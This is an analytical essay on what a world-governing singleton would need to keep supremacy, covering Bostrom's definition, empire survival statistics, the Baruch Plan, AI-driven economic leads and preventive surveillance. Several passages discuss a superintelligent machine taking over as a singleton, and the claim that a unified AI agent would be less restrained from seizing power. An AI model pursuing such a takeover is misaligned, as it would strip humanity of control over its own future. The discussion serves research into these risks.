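# What a world-governing singleton would have to do to keep its supremacy and steer its domain

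## What a singleton is and what its two powers demand

In writing about humanity's long-term future, a singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives this agency two powers: the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

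The definition doesn't specify who rules or how well, and Bostrom thought a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He also thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. Whether any particular world order could qualify depends on what the two powers require in practice.

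### The range of cases

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human mind, would also be a singleton if nothing else were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. So would a "transcending upload", his term for a human mind transferred to a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent.

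Other cases have no ruler. All sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept basically the same values, and Bostrom counts those values and everyone who holds them as an "agency" in a broad sense. A single moral code might also spread everywhere, for example one that tells its followers to favour each other. Once enough people follow such a code and can monitor each other and enforce it, outsiders do better by joining, so everyone may end up adopting it. Bostrom adds that the code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, so a universal norm against theft would not qualify.

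The leaderless cases are the hardest to reconcile with the two powers. A world of like-minded people can prevent a threat only if their shared values include a readiness to act together against someone who stops sharing them. Without that readiness, they merely happen to agree for now, and the first determined dissenter meets no resistance. The moral code has enforcement built in, but it seems fair to count mere convergence as a singleton only where enforcement accompanies it.

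A singleton can also be diverse and unobtrusive. Bostrom allows it to contain a huge variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. He also imagines a machine singleton that its inhabitants would hardly notice, because it only enforces a few background conditions such as security. LessWrong's wiki entry *Singleton* (2020) similarly describes a singleton that permits diverse forms of organisation within strict limits. World government in the ordinary sense is one of several kinds of singleton.

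A government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lie within reach of Earth. A singleton must be supreme over everyone who could interfere with it, and an independent colony within reach can refuse the government's decisions or build weapons against it, however complete the government's control of Earth. Two singletons can coexist only if they are too far apart to affect each other. A world government could therefore stop being a singleton without anything changing on Earth, as soon as a settlement elsewhere became able to act independently.

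Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), helps clarify how much control "effective control over major features" requires. It describes a singleton simply as some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems. In these problems, everybody would gain from mutual restraint, but each party gains by breaking it. Arms races are the standard example; another is a race to colonise space that uses up the resources everyone is racing for. On this reading, the major features are those a singleton must control to solve such problems: who may build which weapons, who may claim which territory and resources, and how fiercely groups may compete. It need not control local customs.

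### Hegemons, decisive leads and the wise-singleton threshold

A hegemon is the strongest state in a world that still has others. Its rivals keep their own armies and can refuse its demands on important matters, even when it is far stronger than they are. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only nuclear power, and Bostrom judges that it may have had a decisive military advantage, or at least the means to get one. It could in theory have struck, or threatened to strike, any rival's nuclear industry, as Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated at the time.

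In 1946 Washington proposed the Baruch plan, under which a United Nations agency would have taken control of uranium and thorium mining and of nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he could see that the other members would outvote the Soviet bloc, and the American nuclear monopoly ended three years later. A hegemon with the most powerful weapons in history could not get its main rival to accept a binding decision on the matter it cared about most, on any terms it was willing to offer.

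The United States may have held a decisive strategic advantage in those years, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that such an advantage is relative to circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominator may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

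The holder of such an advantage may not use it. Bostrom writes that human organisations might hold back because they are averse to risk, they follow rules that forbid certain acts, they are unsure what would happen next, and conquest can be extremely expensive. Each member of the winning group also has some reason not to start, because they could be shut out later. If sixty members of a hundred-strong group can seize power and exclude the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then exclude the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Bostrom argues that these factors would restrain a superintelligent machine less, especially the last one, if the machine is a single unified agent.

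Using the advantage doesn't guarantee that the result will last, either. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) survey the view that the first actor to build superintelligent AI will overpower everyone else, and note that it is unclear whether a state that "won" in this way could remain internally stable. Winning removes external threats for a time, whereas the first power covers both external and internal threats indefinitely. A singleton can also exist without anyone ever having held a decisive lead, for example if it came about by treaty or through the spread of a moral code.

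A set of capabilities exceeds Bostrom's "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" if and only if a patient system that has those capabilities and understands existential risk could colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe, provided it faced no intelligent opposition or competition. He thinks the threshold is very low. Present-day humanity is well past it, and he suggests that humans with stone axes and fire may have been past it twenty thousand years ago. Because natural catastrophes are rare, a wise singleton with today's technology could take its time, postponing synthetic biology or machine intelligence until it had improved its education and collective decision-making.

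This does not mean that being a singleton is easy, because the definition assumes away all opposition and so takes the first power for granted. The slow strategy also assumes much of the second, because postponing a dangerous technology means stopping everyone in the domain from developing it. The threshold measures an agent's absolute power over nature, but supremacy depends on its power relative to everyone else, which no fixed level of technology guarantees.

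### Can any agency prevent "any threats"?

The first power may be impossible if taken literally. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, defines an inevitable threat as one that will eventually eliminate an agency whatever the agency does, though the agency may be able to delay it for a finite time. A universal inevitable threat is one that is inevitable for every possible agency. If one such threat exists, no agency can prevent all threats to itself, so there are no singletons in Bostrom's strict sense.

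The post describes several plausible ways that every agency could come to an end. The universe may reach heat death, a state of maximum entropy in which no information processing can happen. Its expansion may tear all matter apart (the Big Rip), or the universe may collapse. Some resource that every agency needs may run out before then. The vacuum of space may also be only metastable, in which case a bubble of lower-energy vacuum could form by chance and spread at the speed of light, destroying whatever it reached.

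The objection seems right about the literal wording, but it weakens the concept much less. "Ability to prevent any threats" can naturally be read more weakly, to mean that the probability of the agency losing its supremacy within a stated period is below a stated level. Heat death is then irrelevant for any period people might plan for, since Bostrom estimates that the universe won't become too inhospitable for information processing for at least trillions of years. Vacuum decay, if it is possible, adds a risk that no institution can change, and the total probability has to include it. None of these events would give supremacy to another agent, so readers who care more about the singleton's position among other agents than about its existence can set them aside.

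On the weaker reading, being a singleton is a matter of degree, so anyone who claims that a world order would qualify has to specify a period and a probability.

### What a constant yearly risk allows

Suppose the yearly risk of losing supremacy is a constant *p*. The chance of lasting *T* years is then (1 − *p*)^*T*. Setting this equal to one half gives *p* ≈ 0.693/*T*, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the risk must be under about 0.07% a year. For a million years, it must be under about 0.00007%, or seven in ten million. Even odds are a modest standard for something that is supposed to be able to prevent threats, and the maximum yearly risk falls quickly as the required odds rise.

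| Period | Even chance of lasting | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.69% a year | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.00007% | 0.00001% | 0.000001% |

These figures are for all causes together. If ten independent dangers each carry a 0.01% yearly risk, the total is about 0.1% a year, which is too high for the singleton to have even odds of lasting a thousand years.

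Bostrom went further and suggested that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it block every internal challenge. This can hold only if the risk of failure keeps falling fast enough, because under a constant risk, however small, the chance of lasting forever is zero. If the yearly risk is 0.1% in the first century and halves in every century after that, the chance of never failing is about 82%. If it stays at 0.1%, the chance of lasting even 1,000 years is about 37%. Claims that artificial general intelligence could lock institutions in place are, in effect, claims that the risk would keep falling fast enough.

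### How long states and empires have lasted

No singleton has ever existed, so the nearest evidence comes from states and empires. Arbesman (2011) found that the lifetimes of 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE fit an exponential distribution well, with a mean of about 220 years. Lifetimes follow this distribution when the risk of ending is the same every year. Here that risk is about 0.45% a year, which gives an empire roughly a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

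The result held up in a larger sample of 168 empires from the last five thousand years, which Ciliberti (2025) analysed in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*. Their mean lifespan was 298 years and their median 210. A standard statistical test found no significant departure from the exponential curve, though he notes that this does not prove the curve is right. The mean implies that an empire had about a 0.34% risk of ending each year. He also tracked each empire's size over its life by counting the modern countries it covered. Those that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until the end, with no loss of territory to warn that it was coming.

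In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death at each age, to hundreds of premodern states. The risk of a state ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. If the risk were constant, an empire of 400 years would be exactly as likely to fall next year as one of 40. According to an article on Resilience, the rise and levelling off appeared in both databases that the team used, one of which, Seshat, contributed 291 polities. Because the risk levels off, a few states, unlike people, get to be extremely old.

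The two findings differ less than they seem to. Arbesman found two curves that fitted his data on empires somewhat better than the exponential, but he kept the exponential because it needs only one parameter. One of those curves was the gamma distribution, which for some parameter values gives a risk that rises and then levels off, as in the other finding. With 41 cases, it would be hard to distinguish that pattern from the constant risk the exponential implies. If Scheffer and colleagues are right, a quiet first fifty years would be very weak evidence of how a world order would fare over the next two hundred.

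It is much less clear how far any of this applies to a singleton, partly because definitions of an end differ. Ciliberti's database treats Rome and Byzantium as one entity but every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. The other database in the Scheffer study, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, has a strict version that counts only a loss of sovereignty lasting more than 25 years. A coup that replaced a singleton's rulers but left its institutions running would count as an end under one convention but not under another.

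The larger difference is that empires had neighbours. Ciliberti attributes the constant risk to competition. An old empire is no safer than a young one because its rivals keep adapting too. A singleton has no outside rivals, so its risk should be lower. Removing such rivals would cut Arbesman's 0.45% a year to the 0.07% needed for even odds of lasting a thousand years only if they accounted for about 85% of all endings. Starting from Ciliberti's figure, the share would be about 79%. Neither study sorts the endings by cause, and CSER listed that as work still to do.

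Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states may age because of environmental degradation, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions. These mechanisms are unproven, but all of them can operate in a world with no foreign powers, and a singleton would face them with no neighbours to copy or be rescued by. All the states in their study were premodern. In a University of Exeter release, Scheffer accepts that modern societies differ in many ways but says they are not immune. Modern surveillance and administration might push the risk far below the historical rate, or modern weapons might push it above. We can't tell from the historical record which will happen, but a claim of thousand-year stability is hard to believe without an explanation, because it implies a yearly risk of about a fifth of the historical rate or less.

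### The tasks

To hold the first power, a singleton would have to:

- stay stronger than any rival, including coalitions that do not exist yet;
- detect dangerous acts before they succeed, because punishment comes too late when one success is enough to end the order;
- keep the loyalty of the soldiers, officials or machines that carry out its decisions;
- keep the consent of the population, or at least its acquiescence;
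- preserve its purpose through changes of leadership, slow changes in its values, and disasters.

The second power requires it to:

- raise taxes, allocate territory and administer a whole world;
- limit competition among the groups it contains and steer the technology they develop.

Two further tasks fall under both powers. The first is to govern settlements too far away to receive orders quickly, and to deal with any civilisation the singleton meets. The second is to find and correct its own mistakes without giving its opponents a way to overthrow it.

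## Remaining stronger than any rival power

In a 1919 lecture, *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a human community that successfully claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Bodyguards and town police may use force too, but only because the state lets them. A singleton needs the same monopoly over its whole domain. It could tolerate regional police and perhaps regional armies, as long as no state, region, company or coalition had the forces to defeat it or make it back down.

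A singleton can lose its supremacy by backing down as well as by being defeated. If a region can ignore a ban on a weapon because nobody dares to enforce it, the singleton is no longer supreme, even though its government and armies are intact.

### Does a large lead last?

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states with no ruler above them tend to balance against whichever state is strongest, by building up their own arms or allying with each other, because they can't be sure what it will do with its strength. After the Soviet collapse, he called unipolarity, a world with a single great power, the least durable arrangement, because the leader weakens itself by taking on too many tasks abroad, and because other states worry about how it will behave later even if it behaves well now.

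Robert Gilpin put more weight on economics. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he argued that economies grow at different rates, that the leader's technology and military methods spread to others, and that the cost of defending its position tends to rise faster than its income. Eventually the leader's privileges no longer match its strength. In the past, this mismatch usually led to what he called a hegemonic war, fought over who would lead the whole system.

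William Wohlforth disagreed about balancing, arguing in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that whether states ally against the strongest power depends on the size of its lead. An alliance can hope to beat a state that is slightly ahead, but if the leader is far ahead in wealth, arms and technology at once, the alliance would have to include almost every other state, and each member would prefer the others to bear the burden and the risk of retaliation. Many states also fear their neighbours more than a distant leader. Wohlforth expected no state to match the United States in any of the main elements of power for many decades.

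No alliance of all the other great powers has formed against the United States since then, which supports Wohlforth's view. But China's economy, adjusted for local prices, overtook the American one in the mid-2010s without the help of a coalition. A large lead seems to discourage others from allying against the leader without stopping them from growing. A singleton should therefore probably worry more about a rival outgrowing it, as Gilpin describes, than about a coalition forming against it, as Waltz does.

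### Nuclear weapons and the margin a singleton needs

Nuclear weapons let a weak actor resist a strong one because the strong one could win a war and still suffer losses it won't accept. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the example of the United States, which might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to risk losing a major city to do so. North Korea, whose economy is less than a thousandth of the world's, has also built nuclear weapons that any attacker must take into account.

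To overcome this kind of deterrence, a singleton would have to destroy nearly every weapon before its owner could use it. Suppose a region has 100 warheads and a first strike has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Raising that chance to 90% would require about a 99.9% chance of destroying each warhead. If the region had only ten warheads, the original 95% would give a 60% chance of destroying them all. Stopping a region from acquiring an arsenal is therefore far easier than disarming it afterwards.

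With ordinary forces, the margin depends on the balance between attack and defence. If an attacker needs *k* times the defender's strength, a region with a share *s* of all military force can hold out against everyone else when *s* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). Military planners often use the rule of thumb that attackers need a three-to-one advantage, which would let a region with just over a quarter of the world's force resist the rest. If attackers needed ten to one, about 9% would be enough. These figures are rough, because analysts dispute the three-to-one rule even for the local battles it describes, and the formula assumes that the singleton can use all its forces against the region.

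Where defence is easy, rivals can't easily overthrow the singleton, but small regions can refuse its decisions. A modest military advantage is enough to coerce any region where attack is easy, but a surprise strike on the singleton's own command centres may also succeed there, so it would need dispersed forces, backup commanders and early warning.

### Ways to keep the margin

If the singleton disarms every region down to police weapons, it needs only a modest army to defeat any of them. Its margin of safety is then the time a region would need to rearm, and it must notice and act within that time. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and forbade it an air force. In 1935, Germany announced that it had an air force and was bringing back conscription. The victors could probably still have stopped the rearmament, but they only protested.

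A singleton could instead let others keep their weapons and maintain a superior arsenal. It would not have to enter anyone's territory or believe anyone's declarations, but its costs would rise whenever somebody else armed. In 1889, Britain decided that its navy should be at least as strong as the next two combined. By 1912, it was aiming only for a 60% lead over Germany in modern battleships. A singleton would have to outmatch all possible opponents combined, and even then a few well-hidden nuclear weapons could deter it.

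Members could also pool their forces under a joint command, so that no region has its own army to rebel with. The United Nations Charter provided for a weaker arrangement, in which members would agree to make forces available to the Security Council, but no member has ever concluded such an agreement. NATO has an integrated command, but its units remain national, and France withdrew its own in 1966. Regions would find it harder to withdraw their soldiers from units that mixed soldiers from many regions and depended on shared supplies. The singleton would then rely heavily on the joint force's loyalty, since no other army could stop a coup by its soldiers.

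John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) describes a way to make others less eager to resist. He studied the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945, and argued that a victorious state can preserve its position by limiting its own power. It joins institutions that give weaker states a say and make it harder for the leader to dominate or abandon them. In return, they accept its lead. The resulting order takes fewer resources to maintain because it needs less coercion, and it may outlast the leader's peak strength.

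If the singleton is a joint institution of states, it must be able to overrule its strongest member, which could otherwise break the rules when it likes. The institution therefore needs forces or other means of pressure that this member doesn't control. Rules that bind the strongest member might also let other members block decisions, but this is compatible with supremacy because the institution is the supreme power, not the strongest state within it.

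Disarmament with pooled forces comes closest of the four to meeting the definition, because it leaves no independent power to deter the singleton. It is also the hardest to achieve by consent, since each state has to give up its means of resistance before it knows how the new authority will behave.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest historical case is the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946 and Stalin refused. It would have taken one kind of weapon, the atomic bomb, away from every state.

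It grew out of a report by five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer influenced them most. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the important work in atomic energy. They relied less on inspectors than on having the Authority own the plants, materials and processes needed for a bomb. They left out enforcement because penalties might have suggested distrust of the Soviet Union. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes their approach as one of transparency and cooperative security.

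President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate, and Baruch kept most of the scheme but added punishment. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech of 14 June to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under his proposal, the Authority would:

- survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control;
- manage every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material, and own what it produced;
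- license and inspect all other atomic activities, with free access for its staff;
- have the sole right to conduct research on atomic explosives.

Baruch thought the Authority had to lead the world in atomic knowledge, because it couldn't otherwise recognise misuse. Its legal monopoly on dangerous plants would also make inspection easier, because any such plant run by someone else would be a violation. The Authority's plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world.

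Baruch wanted penalties for five kinds of violation, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and interfering with its work. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto these penalties, because punishment had to be fast. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the commission. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant on its own soil might need 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

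However, the Authority would have had no army. Removing the veto would have made it lawful to punish the Soviet Union, but would not have created an international force that could do it. In practice, the United States would have had to do most of the enforcement, so the scheme would have relied on its strongest member for a task in which it was supposed to replace national power.

The order of the steps was just as contentious. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its knowledge only once the system of control was working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then consider how to enforce the ban. He also refused to give up the veto.

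Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that friendly governments were also unhappy with American inflexibility. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had complained about it, and only Australia and Brazil still supported Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. All three voted with him in the end, on 30 December, when the commission adopted his plan 10-0 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude from their review of the years 1944 to 1951, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, that radical schemes for international control can get broad support. But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

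The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's personal archive which suggest that dropping the clause on punishment would not have been enough to win Soviet agreement. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946, shortly after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether, he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where he kept his veto. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

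An American aide recorded a private conversation in which a Soviet diplomat said that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference or control. The Americans did not test how firm this position was. According to the Department of Energy, they considered no concessions on the Authority or the order of the steps, partly because they were rapidly demobilising while Soviet troops remained in Europe.

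Better drafting could not have solved the problem both governments faced. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The United States would have had to give up its one clear military advantage, relying on Soviet promises. Any singleton that forms by agreement has to get through a similar period, when its members have begun to give up their own defences but it can't yet protect them.

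*You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on LessWrong, records that the UN commission was dissolved in 1952 and that the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency was created in 1957.

### When one region grows faster

Even a successful Baruch Plan would have left its members free to grow at different rates. Suppose one region produces 5% of the world's output and the rest of the world produces 95%, or 19 times as much. If the region grows faster by a constant gap *g*, with growth compounding continuously, it catches up with the rest after ln(19)/*g* years, which is about 59 years for a gap of 5 percentage points and about 10 years for a gap of 30.

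A growth gap of 5 percentage points lasting decades is unusual, but it has happened. By official figures, China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year from 1978 to 2010, while the world economy grew by about 3%.

The region may not need parity. If military strength is proportional to output, the rule for holding out against an attacker gives earlier dates:

| Advantage an attacker needs | Share at which the region can hold out | Years, growing 5 points faster | Years, growing 30 points faster |
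|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 59 | 10 |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 37 | 6 |
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 13 | 2 |

If one region's growth rate exceeds the others' by 5 percentage points, a singleton has at least a decade to respond. It could tax the region, help the others grow or renegotiate the region's place in the order. With a gap of 30 points, the region could, within a single term of office, become impossible to coerce.

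### Whether AI would create a lead or remove one

Most economic forecasts for AI imply growth gaps far below 30 points. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), which argues for American dominance in AI, collects estimates of how much AI will raise output. Goldman Sachs expects a gain of 7% worldwide over ten years, and the highest estimate that assumes only partial automation is 45% for the United States over the same period. Even if one region gained 45% and the others nothing, its growth advantage would be under 4 points a year, and a region with 5% of world output would need almost 80 years to catch up with the rest of the world combined.

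A small region could catch up quickly if AI can do every human task. The Council cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth then rises to 45% a year. If a region with 5% of output grew that fast while the rest grew at 3%, it would match the combined output of the rest in under nine years. The Council largely leaves this case out of its analysis.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how AI could let one economy outgrow all others. Today, more output does not automatically mean faster growth, because people don't multiply as fast as machines can. Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn output into more workers, who produce more output, so growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger. In the simplest version, output follows *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* is a constant.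 The growth rate is then proportional to the size of the economy, so the larger of two separate economies gains a growing share of their combined output. If one starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%, the larger has about 86% once it has grown tenfold and 98% after growing a hundredfold.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it, so it would need to start with more than half. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, and points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, the United States would produce about 70% of the world total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

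The harder problem is copying, because a country at the frontier has to discover new technologies, while others can buy them, take them apart or steal them. Companies in the leading country would also want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories are, and those factories might then build the new robots. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. Forethought presents its post as speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would attack first.

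A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks would stop once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know the secrets or be in a position to spy. On this view, even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and faced no attack or very strong trade embargo. The claim about leaks seems plausible for the research itself but less convincing for robots and chips, which a buyer can still take apart.

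The counter-case is that several countries would accelerate together. The Council of Economic Advisers reports a Microsoft finding from November 2025 that only seven countries had a model among the world's best 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was just 11 months behind the United States. If a follower takes the same path 11 months later, the effect on relative size depends on how fast both are growing:

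- at 30% a year, the delay makes the leader about 1.3 times as large as it would otherwise be relative to the follower;
- if output doubles every year, the factor is about 1.9;
- if output doubles every month, it is about 2,000.

A short lag between rivals produces an overwhelming economic lead only if growth is extraordinarily fast. Forethought first estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, an 11-month lag would be uncomfortable but not decisive. Forethought later added that faster doubling had become more plausible.

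Military technology might give a lead sooner. According to Amadori and colleagues, those who expect the first superintelligence to prevail think automated AI research would widen any initial gap. They also describe the opposite view, that AI will replace much human work without producing weapons that let one actor prevail over all others. Katzke and Futerman write that a decisive military advantage requires a very rapid or sudden improvement that defeats nuclear deterrence. Rivals can keep up with a gradual improvement by developing their own systems, and if they can see the improvement coming, they may attack the leader's data centres before it is complete.

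Faster technical progress would also shorten any monopoly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI is likely to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while human decision-making speeds up much less. At ten times the historical pace, the American nuclear monopoly would have lasted about five months. A government with such a lead would have little time to turn it into a lasting order, and an existing singleton would have just as little time to respond to a region that got ahead.

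A company, like a country, could in principle outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines a firm with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of machinery and doubles it every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Forethought considers this plausible but unlikely, because it requires extremely fast replication and a government that doesn't intervene. It also notes that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming most of the solar system's energy, of which less than a billionth reaches Earth.

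### Signs that a lead is slipping

A singleton should watch military spending as well as output. In the example above, the rest of the world has 19 times the region's output. But if the region spends 20% of its output on arms and the rest of the world spends 2%, the rest of the world has only 1.9 times the region's military budget. A region that suddenly spends much more on arms could become hard to coerce decades before its economy catches up.

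In technology, the singleton would need to track how long rivals take to match each important capability it develops. A two-year lead gives no protection if the singleton needs three years to put a new defence into service. It would also need to track how much rivals depend on key supplies. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that almost all Chinese AI models were trained on American hardware, so a growing number trained on Chinese chips would show that the United States was losing a means of pressure. The Council also puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 74%, but the underlying data covers only 10 to 20% of the total, so small changes in the estimated share mean little.

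A rival's spending on hidden weapons stores, mobile launchers and submarines should concern the singleton more than equal spending on tanks, because these make a first strike by the singleton less likely to succeed. If several regions set up a joint command or shared stockpiles outside the singleton's control, that would suggest a coalition was forming.

The clearest sign that a region has become too strong for the singleton to control may be the singleton's own conduct. If it starts granting the region exemptions it refuses to others, or stops issuing orders the region would dislike, it may already believe it can't enforce its orders there. It may also be choosing to be tolerant, so observers would have to check whether it still enforces unpopular decisions there when something important is at stake.

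## Detecting dangerous acts before they succeed

A region that wants to challenge a singleton has to build an army first, which takes years and is hard to hide, but an individual with a sufficiently destructive weapon might give no warning. If one person can kill millions, punishment comes too late to help the victims, and the threat of it won't stop someone who is willing to die. Against that kind of weapon, a singleton would need preventive policing, the capacity to stop highly illegal acts before they succeed.

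No police force has ever been able to detect every dangerous act before it succeeds. Every state tries to prevent murder, and murders still happen in all of them. States survive this because each murderer does limited damage. How many such failures a singleton could survive depends on how much damage one person can do.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

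His main example is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could have tried to keep this secret, but other scientists would have rediscovered it. They could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some, and explosions would have destroyed many cities before the search was finished.

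The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

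- states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly disapprove of the act;
- the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake;
- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

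Bostrom thinks that changing people's motives would achieve little against a weapon that anyone can use, and guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how many members of this residual it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology that doesn't exist yet. It might be one or thousands. If the possibilities span three to six orders of magnitude, each equally likely, then halving the residual (a change of 0.3 orders of magnitude) makes a difference in only 5 to 10% of cases.

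He also rejects a general halt to technology, because it would require ending invention almost everywhere and would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones would delay the danger, but not for long if destruction stays easier than defence. The remaining options are better policing and better global governance.

### Which dangers call for surveillance

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would prevent it |
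|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by doing something hugely destructive | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many actors gain by doing slight harm, and the harms add up | Far worse global warming | Global governance, usually with ordinary penalties |
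| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution and risk assessment beforehand |

A singleton has global governance by definition, so it could deal with types 2a and 2b without watching everybody. It could order every region to dismantle its nuclear weapons, then send inspectors to check. It could also fine polluters after the fact, because dangerous emissions take years to build up and a few evaders do little harm. In a world that still had rival states, more domestic surveillance might even make type 2a worse, because, as Bostrom points out, the bloodiest wars have depended on governments' ability to tax and conscript their own people.

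Surveillance matters most for Type 1. Whether a technology belongs in this category depends on how destructive it is and how easy it is to use. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to carry out an attack. If the result is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years. One badly policed country would be enough for disaster, so he compares a state that refuses to monitor its citizens in this situation, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

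A singleton may need less policing to stay in power than to keep its population safe. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic dominance and as many reliably loyal AI systems as it needs. It could keep copies of everything important across the world, so only worldwide destruction would stop it from rebuilding. Such an institution could lose ten cities and remain supreme, though a singleton made up of human officials living in those cities would be much more fragile. The main uncertainty the paper mentions is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power is centralised enough. Even if a singleton could survive losing its cities, it would hardly control the main features of its domain if it couldn't protect them.

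### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with a scheme he calls the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell. In Bostrom's scheme, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and audio to a data centre, where AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects.

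If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or armed police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. AI and human overseers watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways people could use the system.

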